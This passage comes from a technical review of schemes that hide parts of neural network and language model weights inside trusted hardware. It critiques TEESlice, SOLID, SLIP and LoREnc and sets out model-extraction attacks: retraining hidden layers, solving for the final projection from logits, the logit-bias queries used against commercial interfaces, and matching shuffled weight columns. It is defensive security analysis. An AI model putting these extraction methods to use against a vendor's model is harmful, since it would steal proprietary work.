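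Every protected model used ResNet-18 as its backbone, whatever the original network was, which also affects the speed results. On a desktop computer, TEESlice was on average 18.37 times as fast as running the original model entirely inside the TEE. For VGG16 the gain was between 27 and 47 times, but much of it probably came from replacing a large network with a smaller one. The comparison is fairer for ResNet-18, where the gain was 6 to 8.5 times. The protected ResNet-18 processed between 47 and 65 images per second, compared with 289 for the unprotected model on the graphics processor.

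The slices took 40.49 per cent of TEESlice's running time. Moving data in and out of the TEE took 35.61 per cent, the non-linear functions took 20.96 per cent, and the backbone took less than 3 per cent. Shrinking the slices further would therefore leave more than half of the running time unchanged.

The evidence for language models is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested TEESlice on BART, an early language model, using three text classification tasks. Copies of the protected model scored no better than black-box copies, but neither attack seems to have learned much, so the test may have been unable to reveal a leak. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, both scored 50.92 per cent, the same as labelling every sentence in the standard validation set positive.

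Li and colleagues later used LoRA layers as the slices. LoRA leaves a model's original weight tables unchanged and trains a pair of thin tables alongside each one. For a 768 × 768 table, the pair they used has 6,144 numbers, about 1 per cent as many as the original. After pruning, the slices accounted for an average of 0.089 per cent of the computation, with almost no change in accuracy. They describe this as protecting large language models, but they tested it on vision transformers, which have a similar architecture and classify images. They measured accuracy and the amount of computation, but did not test the method against an attack.

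A language model also poses a problem for the masks. Its attention layers multiply two sets of numbers that both depend on the user's input. Call them q and k, with masks r and s:

(q + r)(k + s) = qk + qs + rk + rs.

The TEE can compute only rs in advance. To recover qk, it must also compute qs and rk, which takes as much work as the multiplication it was meant to offload. Li and colleagues suggest replacing some attention layers with a linear version that works with masks, but acknowledge that replacing all of them would greatly reduce accuracy. The replacement layers would run outside the TEE, so if the owner trained them on private data, they would expose what TEESlice is meant to keep inside it.

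### The cost of fresh masks

The TEE can safely use each mask only once, and each mask needs its own value of g(r), which takes as much work to calculate as running the layer. If the TEE calculates these values in idle time, users wait less, but the TEE still does the slow computation. If the model's owner calculates them and sends them, the owner's servers do roughly as much work for each prediction as they would by running the backbone themselves.

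The paper's reviewers worried that a device in heavy use might run out of masks, adding overhead that the speed tests did not measure. Zhang and colleagues reply that the device can request a new batch when its supply falls below, say, 5 per cent. This keeps the masks secure, but an on-device model then depends on the model's owner to send new masks regularly.

One shortcut for making new masks is to mix a few stored ones in random proportions. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows that this is unsafe. Every new mask is built from the same few, so an adversary who observes enough masked data can separate the masks from the data by algebra. The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama 3 8B in about six minutes when used against another scheme, which hides weights by shuffling them. TEESlice as published uses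 fresh masks, so the attack would apply only to an implementation that mixed stored masks instead.

TEESlice also requires the owner to train the model in a particular way, so it cannot protect a model that has already been fine-tuned normally. Sun and colleagues designed TensorShield for such models. Others have extended the idea of dividing a model before training. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of defences, lists GNNVault, which extends it to neural networks that process graphs, such as maps of who knows whom.

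### Models with no public base

The attack in this benchmark needs the public model from which the victim was fine-tuned. If a developer pre-trains its model in secret, the adversary lacks that starting point. Another public model of the same architecture would be a poor substitute, because separately trained networks arrange their neurons differently, so their weights don't match position by position. The method used to reorder ShadowNet's filters would fail for the same reason.

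Secret pre-training alone does not make partial encryption safe. The attackers in the PrivDNN tests often succeeded without a public pre-trained model. An attacker could also start from an earlier version of the model if it leaked or the developer released it.

TEESlice has the opposite problem, since it needs a public backbone good enough to build on. A firm that has fine-tuned a downloaded model already has one. A developer whose main asset is its own pre-trained model would have to build on a weaker public model or leave its own model outside the TEE, where an attacker could copy it.

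## Hiding the first or last layers of a language model

A company that sells a language model to a hospital may have to run it on the hospital's machines, because the hospital cannot send patient data elsewhere. Huang and colleagues propose hiding the model's first few layers in a secure device and leaving the rest readable, so that the customer can fine-tune it. In their tests, hiding 2.5 per cent of a 70-billion-parameter model protected it as well as hiding all of it. But in both cases the attacker's copy did no better than guessing, so the tests may show only that the attacks were weak. Hiding the last layer instead clearly failed. Hiding only the final projection, the table that turns the model's internal results into a score for each possible next word, can fail completely, because an attacker with the rest of the model may be able to solve for it.

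### SOLID and its three attacks

Huang and colleagues call their scheme SOLID (Semi-Open Local Infrastructure Deployment). They tested it on five public models standing in for proprietary ones: Llama2-70B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) and Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion). The scheme hides decoder layers. Each has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part.

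Some layers are left readable so that the customer can fine-tune them. After fine-tuning on mathematics, Llama2-70B solved 62.4 per cent of a set of school maths problems with its first two layers hidden, 62.5 per cent with its last two hidden, and 64.1 per cent with none hidden. With every layer hidden, the customer can't fine-tune the model, and it solved 53.2 per cent. The choice between hiding the first two layers and the last two therefore made almost no difference to the customer.

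The adversary substitutes randomly initialized replacement layers for the hidden ones and then retrains in one of the three ways mentioned earlier. FT-all trains every weight in the copy on the full model's answers, FT-closed trains only the replacement layers on those answers, and SEM trains the replacement layers on the hidden layers' outputs.

Each attack used 51,000 examples, half of them exam questions and half general instructions. Huang and colleagues then measured the copy on 16 standard tests, which give 17 scores, and divided each score by the victim model's to get a distillation ratio.

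The table shows the average ratio under FT-all. The guessing row is calculated from the victims' published scores, and the black-box baseline for the recovered share is the result with everything hidden.

| | Llama2-70B | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers hidden by SOLID | First 2 of 80 | First 1 of 32 | First 1 of 32 | First 2 of 32 |
| Ratio with SOLID | 21.9% | 25.3% | 22.5% | 23.9% |
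| Ratio with everything hidden | 22.8% | 25.9% | 22.8% | 22.4% |
| Ratio with only the last layer hidden | 77.9% | 86.5% | 73.7% | 88.9% |
| Recovered share, last layer hidden | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Ratio from guessing | 23.0% | 25.7% | 23.3% | 23.2% |

The paper's text gives 1.25 per cent as the share of Llama2-70B that SOLID hid, but its results table gives 2.5 per cent, which is correct for two layers out of 80. The 1.25 per cent figure is for hiding only the last layer, the setting that Huang and colleagues took from DarkneTZ. The other two attacks, FT-closed and SEM, gave similar results on Llama2-70B. With SOLID, the ratio was 22.6 per cent under FT-closed and 22.4 per cent under SEM. With only the last layer hidden, it was 78.1 and 77.4 per cent.

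### Copies that only guess

The SOLID copy kept essentially none of the model's ability, despite its average ratio of 22 per cent. Eight of the 17 scores come from multiple-choice tests, where guessing gets some answers right. PIQA, a test of everyday practical knowledge, for example, offers two answers to each question, so guessing gets 50 per cent right. Llama2-70B gets 80.7 per cent, so guessing would give a ratio of 62.0 per cent, and the copy's ratio was 62.6. On the other nine scores, where the model has to write its own answer, the copy scored close to zero.

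The black-box copy did no better, so the comparison is between two failed attacks. The black-box attack's failure was predictable because it started with random numbers in every layer and had too little text to train a competent language model from scratch. Its 51,000 examples had at most 512 tokens each, or at most about 26 million in total, while Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion.

A real black-box adversary would start from a public model. Mistral-7B averaged 60.6 per cent in these tests and Llama2-7B 51.4, so someone who wanted a model as good as Llama2-7B could have downloaded Mistral-7B instead of attacking. No public model matches the best proprietary ones, but a public model trained on their answers would still do far better than guessing. The recovered share for SOLID would be well below 0 with such a model as the baseline.

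Huang and colleagues also tested the attack on Llama2-7B with more data. Going from 51,000 to 500,000 examples raised the average ratio from 25.3 to 25.8 per cent with SOLID, and from 86.5 to 96.9 per cent with the last layer hidden. They take the small rise as evidence that SOLID is robust. But even with 500,000 examples, the copy made against SOLID was still guessing. Its MMLU score went from 24.3 to 26.4 per cent, where guessing gets 25, and it solved none of the maths problems. So ten times more data did not make this particular attack work. The test is much more informative about last-layer hiding, because that attack worked from the start and kept improving. The recovered share reached 0.96, assuming the black-box copy would still have been guessing with 500,000 examples.

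### The effect of layer position

Comparing first and last layers is fairest when the same number of each is hidden. When Huang and colleagues hid the last two layers of Llama2-70B, the copy's average ratio was 74.9 per cent, compared with 21.7 per cent when they hid the first two. With the last two layers hidden, the copy matched the victim on MMLU but answered only 52.7 per cent of a set of trivia questions, compared with the victim's 73.5 per cent. It lost more in mathematics, where it solved 27.8 per cent of the problems and the victim solved 53.2 per cent.

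They also moved the hidden part step by step through the layers of smaller models. The next table gives the share recovered under FT-all, based on average scores, for three 32-layer models. In Phi-2 they hid two neighbouring layers at a time, so "first" means the first and second.

| Hidden layer | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 (pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Third | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
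| 17th | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| 25th | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 31st | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.84 |

Late layers were easier to replace in every model, probably because the known layers before them still produce the same intermediate results in the copy as in the victim. When the first layer is missing, every later layer receives the wrong input.

Models differed greatly in how far up the hidden layers could safely be. In Llama2-7B, hiding any single layer up to about the fourteenth defeated the attack. In Phi-2, hiding the second pair of layers instead of the first raised the recovered share from 0.05 to 0.41. Phi-1.5 behaved similarly.

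The protection also went from failing to working abruptly. The first layer of Llama2-7B has about 200 million weights. When Huang and colleagues hid 160 million of them, the copy kept 54.7 per cent of the victim's average score. When they hid the whole layer, it kept 29.5 per cent, which is no better than with everything hidden. If the problem were that the attacker had too little data, hiding another 40 million weights should have made recovery only somewhat worse. More likely, training made no progress once the whole layer was random.

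Serdab shielded the first four layers of image classifiers, which did little against an attacker who started from the public model. This is another reason to doubt that hiding early layers is enough to protect a model. Even if early layers are hard to relearn from random values, they may be easy to relearn from good starting values.

### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues support the choice of early layers with a theorem about a simplified transformer. Each layer in it computes

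φ(X) = X + A(X)X,

where X has one row of numbers per token and A(X) holds the attention weights, which add up to 1 in each row. There is no feed-forward part. The copy has every layer exactly right except one, which sits a fraction α of the way up, and the theorem describes what happens as the number of layers grows without limit.

The proof divides X into a part that all the tokens share and the differences between tokens. According to the paper's lemmas, each layer doubles the shared part and multiplies the differences by at most 1 + β, where β is less than 1 and depends on how large the weights can be. After enough layers the shared part swamps the differences. Every token then has the same row of numbers, and the model cannot tell one word from another. The theorem places a transition at

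α* = log₂(2 ÷ (1 + β)).

If the wrong layer is below this point, the copy's output collapses in this way with probability one, as long as the process that produces the replacement weights has some continuous randomness. The paper assumes that ordinary training does. If the wrong layer is above this point, at least one possible victim has a copy that avoids the collapse on some input.

The theorem has very little bearing on real models. It ignores the size of the error in the replacement layer, so its conclusion would apply even to a copy that matched the original to ten decimal places. The lemmas also apply to the victim's own weights, so by the same reasoning the intact victim would collapse on nearly every input. Real language models do not, and they have feed-forward parts and other weights that the proof leaves out. Designers cannot use the formula to locate the transition either, because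 that would require a value for β. The case for hiding early layers therefore rests on the experiments, in which the transition appeared at around the 14th layer in Llama2-7B, the 24th in Mistral-7B and the first pair in both Phi models.

### The score that chooses the layers

SOLID uses a distillation-difficulty score to set how many layers to hide. This is the removal score described earlier, the model's average loss with random values in the hidden layers and no retraining. The designer hides the first layer, then the first two, and so on, and stops when the score reaches 95 per cent of its value with everything hidden. In Llama2-7B, hiding one layer is enough, as it gives a score of 11.11, compared with 11.19 with everything hidden.

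Those numbers are too high to be very informative. Llama 2 chooses among 32,000 tokens, and giving each the same probability produces a loss of about 10.4, so a model with one random layer already predicts worse than guessing at random. The score has almost no room to rise from there, so it cannot be used to distinguish damage that is hard to repair from damage that is easy to repair.

In the paper's own results, the score sometimes fails to predict how well the retrained copy performs. Hiding only the 27th layer of Mistral-7B scored 10.34 and hiding only the fourth scored 10.71, both not far below the 11.20 for hiding everything, but the retrained copies reached 49.6 and 26.3 per cent of the victim's average score, respectively. In Phi-2, hiding about 0.25 per cent of the weights scored 6.70 and hiding 1 per cent scored 2.00, but the copies performed almost equally well, at 62.4 and 60.1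 per cent.

Huang and colleagues report correlations of −0.92 to −0.98 between the score and the average ratio on four models. Much of this correlation probably comes from the broad difference between early layers, where both the score and the attack reach their limits, and late layers. The correlation was weak on OPT-350M, a small model in which hiding the middle layers gave the best protection, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not work there. The published figures for Phi-2 do not meet the stopping rule either. Hiding its first two layers gives a score of 10.07, 89 per cent of the 11.32 for hiding everything.

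### What a stronger attacker would try

The FT-all attack on Llama2-70B was short, with about 1,200 updates over three passes through 51,000 examples in batches of 128. Its learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ suits a model that needs only small adjustments, but layers that start from random values usually need larger steps. Huang and colleagues say that the training loss had levelled off by the end. Loss can also level off because training is stuck, and the copy's scores, which were no better than guessing on every test, suggest that this happened here.

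The choice of starting values matters more. The target in this experiment was the chat version of Llama2-70B, which Meta fine-tuned from a base model it also published. An adversary who copied the base model's first two layers in place of the missing ones would probably have had a working model before any training. If the vendor keeps the base model secret, the adversary can instead set the last weights in each part of a replacement layer to zero, which makes the layer pass its input through unchanged. Language models often tolerate a skipped layer much better than one with random weights.

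SEM is potentially the most dangerous of the three attacks, because it reduces the theft to a much smaller problem. The adversary can feed any amount of any text into the secure device and record the outputs, with no need for human labels. The first two layers of Llama2-70B have about 1.7 billion weights and output 8,192 numbers per token, so roughly 400 passages of 512 tokens produce as many numbers as there are hidden weights. Data is therefore not scarce, though training may still fail to find the right values.

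The adversary can also choose inputs that split the problem into two steps. The first token in a text can attend only to itself, so the weights that decide where attention goes don't affect its result in any layer. If the device accepts any token in that position, an adversary could fit the remaining weights on first tokens alone, then learn the attention pattern from longer texts.

Huang and colleagues ran SEM with 30 passes through the data and a higher learning rate, and the copy still did no better than guessing. This is the best evidence in SOLID's favour, since the attack had direct access to the hidden layers' outputs. But one failed training recipe is not enough reason to trust the scheme. SEM minimises the squared error, which counts large numbers far more than small ones, and super weights tend to produce enormous outputs in early layers. The training may therefore have matched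 a few huge values and neglected the rest. Rescaling the outputs before training, or running SEM first and then FT-all, would be simple to try, but the paper reports neither. The test with 500,000 examples appears to have used only FT-all.

SOLID has passed a retraining test, but only against attackers who started from random values and never did better than guessing. That is not enough to conclude that 2.5 per cent is a safe fraction for a large model. We can be much more confident that hiding the last layers fails, because a better attack could only make the failure worse.

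### Solving for the final projection

The final projection comes after the last decoder layer. If g(p) is the list of h numbers that the rest of the model computes for a prompt p, the model's scores for the next token are

z = W g(p),

where W has one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. The scores are called logits, and a fixed formula turns them into probabilities. In Llama2-70B, h is 8,192 and l is 32,000, so W has about 262 million weights, or 0.4 per cent of the model.

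An adversary who has every other weight can compute g(p) exactly. If the device returns logits, each one gives a linear equation in the weights of one row of W, and 8,192 independent equations determine that row. The same prompts work for every row. Each position in a text has its own g(p), so 16 passages of 512 tokens would be just enough in principle, and a few more would compensate for rounding errors. A scheme that hides only W therefore fails the exact-recovery test, and the adversary needs no training. The survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar attack from 2021 that reconstructed a private last layer on top of a public BERT, an early language model.

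Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that much of W leaks even when the adversary has no weights whatsoever. They sent a model more than h random prompts and put the logits side by side in a table Q. Each column of Q has l numbers, but since it equals W times a list of only h numbers, at most h columns can be independent. Counting the independent columns gives h, which is the width of the model. A standard factorisation of Q then gives

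W̃ = W G,

where G is an unknown h × h table. On the public Llama 65B model, the error in W after allowing for G was 5 × 10⁻⁵, compared with about 2 × 10⁻² for random weights.

Commercial interfaces did not return all the logits, so the attack had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the top five tokens and let users add a bias to any token's logit. The attackers added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token R that was already the most likely. If yᵢ and y_R are the log-probabilities that come back, then

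zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

Each query therefore revealed four logits relative to that of R. Recovering the projection this way cost about $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage, and OpenAI confirmed the results. For two versions of GPT-3.5, Carlini and colleagues recovered only the width, for $200 and $800. They did not extract the full projections, which they estimated would cost about $2,000 and $8,000.

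Carlini and colleagues say that the stolen layer has little immediate use to an outsider. The attack recovers it only multiplied by the unknown matrix G, and they saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, which are nonlinear. The adversary in a partial-encryption scheme has neither problem, because they can already read the earlier layers and use them to compute g(p), which determines G.

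### Restricting what the interface reveals

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how a user of OpenAI's interface could still find any token's log-probability. The user raises the token's bias until the model just starts to choose it, then calculates the log-probability from that bias. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by late 2025 OpenAI was the only major provider still exposing log-probabilities, and only for a few models.

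Finlayson and colleagues also removed part of the uncertainty in G. Most language models rescale g(p) to a standard size just before the projection, which puts it on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and fitting an ellipsoid to enough outputs reveals how W stretches and shifts its input, leaving only a rotation unknown. This worked well on a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64, but it scales badly because the number of outputs needed is about h²/2 and the computing time for the fit grows as h⁶. For a model the size of Llama 3 70B, they estimated that the queries would cost more than $16 million and the computation would then take thousands of years on their 64-processor set-up.

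Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, call it impractical to recover a complete model with billions of parameters through its interface, though key components are vulnerable. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves that an efficient algorithm can still learn to imitate a model from logit queries, without finding its weights, if a large table of the model's logits is close to a table with few independent columns. This is a theoretical guarantee rather than a practical attack, but it gives designers another reason to keep logits from the adversary.

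A vendor who hides the final projection could program the device to return only the chosen token. That removes the simple equations, provided the device doesn't also accept a logit bias. When they could set a bias but saw no probabilities, Carlini and colleagues still recovered logits at an average of 3.7 queries each. If the device neither returns probabilities nor accepts a bias, the adversary can still train a replacement on the model's answers, as FT-all did for a hidden last decoder layer in SOLID's tests. The final projection should be easier to replace than that layer, since it is a single matrix and the adversary knows its inputs.

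## Hiding the largest singular components of each weight matrix

Most of the schemes so far hide particular weights, neurons or whole layers. SLIP, from Microsoft, and LoREnc, mainly from Samsung, instead split a weight matrix into a sum of two matrices, keep one secret and expose the other. The secret matrix takes little storage, but the model's performance collapses without it. The secret matrix also has exactly the low-rank form that LoRA adapters learn, and in LoREnc's own test, fine-tuning regained about three quarters of the lost score at the recommended setting. In square matrices, the exposed part reveals much more about the secret part than SLIP accounts for.

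### A matrix as a sum of ranked components

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of components, ranked from largest to smallest. Each component is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers and by a scale factor, its singular value. For example,

[10 8; 8 10] = [9 9; 9 9] + [1 −1; −1 1],

where semicolons separate the rows. The singular values are 18 and 2. The full matrix turns the input (1, 1) into (18, 18), and all of that comes from the first component. It turns (1, −1) into (2, −2), and all of that comes from the second. If a designer hides the first component, the remaining matrix still handles (1, −1) perfectly but turns (1, 1) into (0, 0).

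A few components often account for much of a large trained matrix's effect. In *SLIP*, Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024) plot the singular values of several popular models and find that they fall off roughly exponentially in important layers.

A component of a d × d matrix takes about 2d numbers to store, so k components take about 2kd, compared with d² for the whole matrix. The secret share is 2k/d. For 50 components at d = 4,096, this is 2.4 per cent, and the secure processor does the same share of the multiplication. The exposed part is still a full d × d matrix, but every number in it may differ from the original, so the encrypted fraction measures how much information the designer withholds, not how many weights the adversary is missing.

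### SLIP's choice of components

SLIP is for a vendor who wants the customer's device to do most of the work while a secure server holds the valuable part. For each matrix W that the vendor chooses to split,

W = W_C + W_D,

where W_C holds the top k components and stays on the server, and W_D goes to the device. The device gets all the other matrices whole.

Refael and colleagues used removal tests on Llama2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small to choose what to split. For some types of matrix, removing fewer than ten components from one matrix in one block raised perplexity from around 10 to thousands. Those figures are averages over all the blocks, so they could be due to a few very fragile blocks, most likely early ones that contain super weights. Skipping whole blocks did the most damage near the start of the model and somewhat less at the end. The researchers therefore suggest splitting every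 matrix in blocks at both ends and hiding about 50 components of each.

### The masked exchange

The server and the device compute each split layer together, using the same kind of mask as TEESlice. The device multiplies the masked input by W_D. The server then removes the mask's effect, adds the result from W_C and applies the activation function.

In *SLIP-SEC*, Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) prove that the exchange reveals nothing beyond the model's input and output to a device that follows the rules, because someone who knew only the input, the output and the device's own weights could generate messages indistinguishable from the server's. The proof holds however much computing power the adversary has. To catch a device that cheats, they add a random check like the one in TEESlice. With c check vectors, L layers and arithmetic modulo a prime p, a wrong result passes with probability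 at most L/pᶜ.

The proof covers fully connected networks in which the server masks the exchange at every layer after the first, which needs no mask because the device already knows the model's input. The version in the 2024 paper splits only some layers. When the layer after a split layer is not itself split, the server sends the device the true result with no mask. If a single split layer sits between two layers that are not split, the device knows both its input and its output, and can solve for W from enough examples. Refael and colleagues give this attack as their reason for using masks. Splitting several layers in a row hides the results between them, but the device still sees the group's inputs and outputs. SOLID's SEM attack trained replacement layers on that kind of data.

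For a simplified Llama 2 with 70 of its 224 matrices split, Refael and colleagues calculate that SLIP's server does 1.5 per cent of the operations. This estimate appears to assume that the server makes each mask by mixing 50 stored ones, the shortcut that Saini and colleagues showed to be unsafe. With fresh masks, the server would have to multiply each one by W_D in advance, which adds up to about 31 per cent of the model's work.

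The estimated total delay of 222 milliseconds is also too low. It includes 71 milliseconds for moving data, but the paper's formula and settings give about 3 seconds. It also counts the 35-millisecond network delay only once, although the two sides must exchange data dozens of times.

### What SLIP measured

The proof does not address whether W_D is useful to a thief on its own. Both papers call a split "safe" if an adversary who has W_D and can query the model does no better than one who can only query it. This means the recovered share must be close to 0 for every feasible attack. Refael and colleagues hypothesize that all large language models have a safe split. Jain and colleagues rely on the earlier paper for evidence of this.

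That evidence is one experiment on Phi-2. Refael and colleagues split the model in five ways and made a sixth copy with random weights. All the exposed models performed at chance level. They then used LoRA to fine-tune each one for ten passes over Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers. Recovery was easier when more of the model was exposed, and the splits that hid between 2.5 and 8 per cent "remained robust against recovery". The text gives no scores for this, so the share recovered cannot be calculated from it.

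The attack tested was also weaker than the one the paper says it defends against. The paper's adversary can query the model freely, but the attack used Alpaca, whose answers came from a different model. The copy with random weights is a poor black-box baseline, for the same reason as in SOLID's tests. The paper also does not state the rank of the LoRA adapter (the width of its thin matrices), and an adapter with a lower rank than the hidden part cannot fully restore it.

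### The missing part has the form of an adapter

A LoRA adapter of rank r is the product of a d × r table, B, and an r × d table, A. SLIP's hidden part has the same form, with k in place of r. An adapter of rank 50 could therefore exactly restore a matrix that is missing 50 components, if training found the right values. *PiSSA* (2024) uses the same split for ordinary fine-tuning, freezing the remainder and training the top components as an adapter. But PiSSA starts from the true components, which a thief would have to find. *HD-PiSSA* (2025) describes them as a better starting point than random numbers.

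The exposed matrix makes that much easier. In the small example above, it maps (1, 1) to (0, 0), and an intact matrix would almost never map a nonzero input to zero. The adversary can therefore tell that the hidden component acts on (1, 1) and, by the same reasoning, that its output is a multiple of (1, 1), so only the component's size is unknown.

The same reasoning works for larger square matrices. After the designer removes k components, the exposed matrix gives zero for k independent input directions and can no longer produce k independent output directions. Standard software can find both sets. If the columns of V and U hold these input and output directions, then

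W_C = U M Vᵀ,

where M is an unknown k × k table. With 50 components hidden, M has 2,500 numbers, whereas the components themselves take about 410,000. Llama2-7B has four square attention matrices in each block, so splitting ten blocks would leave only 100,000 unknown numbers in those matrices. An adversary could train just these numbers to match the model's answers.

Refael and colleagues give a version of this argument for k = 1 and conclude that a designer has to hide at least two components. But hiding two leaves only four unknown numbers in a square matrix. The attack would be less precise if the vendor rounded the exposed numbers heavily, and it reveals less about rectangular matrices, such as those in the feed-forward layers. Neither SLIP paper tests the attack. A designer could probably block it by leaving small random values in the hidden directions instead of zeros. The adversary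 would then have to learn all 410,000 numbers by ordinary LoRA training. Jain and colleagues' exchange would still work, because it accepts any two matrices that add up to W. Zhou and colleagues point out a related weakness in disguises that add a secret low-rank matrix to the weights, which leave most of each column's direction readable.

There is good evidence that adversaries can relearn a secret adapter when the rest of the model works. In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) attacked image classifiers that consisted of a public model and a secret adapter of rank 4. They generated images from the class names and used 10,000 queries. Their main method reached 83 to 97 per cent of the victim's accuracy on five datasets. An attacker who had to build on a different public model reached only 49 to 76 per cent. Taking this second attacker as the black-box baseline gives recovered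 shares of 0.61 to 0.86. SLIP's adversary has a harder task, because training has to start from an exposed model that does not work at all.

### LoREnc

*LoREnc* applies the idea to models that run entirely on a user's device, with adapters for particular tasks. It needs no training or data:

1. Remove the top four components, L, from each protected matrix W, and ship W − L.
2. Add L to each task's adapter BA.
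3. Decompose the sum L + BA. Keep its top four components in a TEE as the key, and ship the rest as the adapter.
4. Rotate the shipped adapter's two tables by a random matrix and its inverse. This leaves their product unchanged but removes a pattern that would reveal the encryption.

The shipped matrix, the shipped adapter and the key add up to W + BA, so an authorised user gets the original results for each task. The base model without an adapter stays broken for everyone.

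The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text. Its CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption, fell from 0.267 to 0.118. Among language models, perplexity rose by 120 for GPT-2 and by 8,793 for Llama 3 8B. Removal was less effective on Sana-0.6B, a compact image generator. Dogs and aeroplanes were still recognisable after four components were removed from its attention matrices, and removing 16 was necessary to make them unrecognisable.

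The researchers then fine-tuned the broken Stable Diffusion for one pass through datasets of different sizes. The last row of the table is calculated from their scores.

| Components hidden | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden numbers, relative to model size | 0.05% | 0.19% | 0.78% | 3.11% |
| Extra running time on a phone | 0.22% | 0.22% | 19.0% | 28.1% |
| CLIP score before fine-tuning | 0.125 | 0.118 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
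| After 1,000 samples | 0.193 | 0.159 | 0.147 | 0.135 |
| After 10,000 samples | 0.242 | 0.211 | 0.201 | 0.169 |
| After 100,000 samples | 0.249 | 0.231 | 0.220 | 0.187 |
| Share of lost score regained | 87% | 76% | 66% | 41% |

The paper concludes that LoREnc "consistently prevents meaningful FM [foundation model] recovery". That is hard to reconcile with an attack that regained 76 per cent of the lost score at the recommended setting of four components. Hiding more components helped, but even with 64 hidden, the score was still rising as the attacker used more data. The removal scores were about the same in all four columns, so they don't show how much an attacker could recover.

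The attack was also brief. One pass through 1,000 samples in batches of 32 gives only about 30 updates, and an attacker could make many passes. The paper does not say whether the attacker trained every weight or a LoRA adapter, so it may not have tested LoRA, the most natural attack on a low-rank secret. It also has no black-box baseline.

The same experiment includes the retraining test missing from *NNSplitter*. The researchers used that scheme to alter 2,295 of Stable Diffusion's weights, which lowered the score to 0.187. Fine-tuning on 1,000 samples restored it to the original 0.267, so changing a few thousand weights gave almost no protection against retraining. With 100,000 samples the score reached 0.251, so the longer training may have reduced quality. If so, 0.251 is close to the best this attack could do, and LoREnc's 0.231 is nearer to full recovery than it appears in the table.

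### Several related models

Releasing several versions of a model creates another risk. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, show that an adversary with several LoRA-tuned versions of a secret base model can often calculate the base. Each version's matrix is W + Mᵢ, where W is the same in all of them and Mᵢ is a different low-rank change. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, starts by averaging the versions to get a first estimate of W, and then repeats two steps:

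1. Subtract the estimate from each version and keep the top r components of the difference as the estimate of Mᵢ.
2. Subtract each Mᵢ from its version and average the results to get a better estimate of W.

The attack needs no data and never runs the model, and Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence against it. Five fine-tuned versions were enough for an image classifier and for Stable Diffusion, while the language model Mistral-7B required 8 to 12. Recovering Mistral-7B's weights took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers compared images from the recovered and original models on a measure of visual difference where 0 means identical. The recovered model scored 0.009, while the fine-tuned versions averaged 0.514.

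LoREnc tests its scheme against Spectral DeTuning and finds that the recovered weights stay far from the originals however many adapters the attacker collects. But this is weak evidence that L is hard to recover. Spectral DeTuning estimates the base that all the versions share, and since every version lacks L, the estimate is roughly W − L, which the adversary already has. The attack succeeded against an alternative design with randomly generated keys, probably because the missing part then varied between versions.

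A vendor who ships several fine-tuned versions of one secret model should therefore hide the same components in all of them. Hiding different components for each customer would give Spectral DeTuning the variation it needs. Splitting different blocks in different versions would be even worse, because an adversary could take each block from a version that exposes it whole and assemble a model that differs from the base only by small fine-tuning changes.

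## Disguising the weights left outside protection

Some designers disguise the weights they leave outside a TEE by shuffling, rescaling or masking them. Only the small secret that reverses the disguise stays inside the TEE. Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 broke almost every disguise tested, usually recovering nearly all of the victim model's accuracy. One scheme from September 2026 limited the attacker to about the black-box baseline, but only against an attack built for older schemes.

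### Why shuffled and rescaled columns still match

Most of the computation in a language model is multiplications XW, where X is the input and W a weight matrix. Each column of W produces one column of the output. If the owner moves or rescales a column of W, the matching output column is moved or rescaled in the same way. The TEE can reverse this with one division per output value and some copying.

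Take a private matrix with three columns:

W = [1 2 0; 2 0 3; −2 1 4].

The owner moves the third column to the front, then multiplies the columns in their new order by 2, 10 and 3. The graphics processor receives

W′ = [0 10 6; 6 20 0; 8 −20 3].

For the input (1, 1, 1), the processor returns (14, 10, 9). The TEE divides by 2, 10 and 3 to get (7, 1, 3), then restores the original order to get the true output, (1, 3, 7).

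The disguise changes all nine numbers in the matrix but preserves the proportions within each column. For example, the disguised column (0, 6, 8) is twice the private column (0, 3, 4). If we picture each column as an arrow, the owner has reordered the arrows and changed their lengths but kept their directions.

Suppose the owner fine-tuned W from the public matrix [1.1 2 0.1; 2 0.1 3; −1.9 1 3.9]. An adversary can compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

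| | Public column 1 | Public column 2 | Public column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised column 1 | −0.11 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Disguised column 2 | 1.00 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Disguised column 3 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

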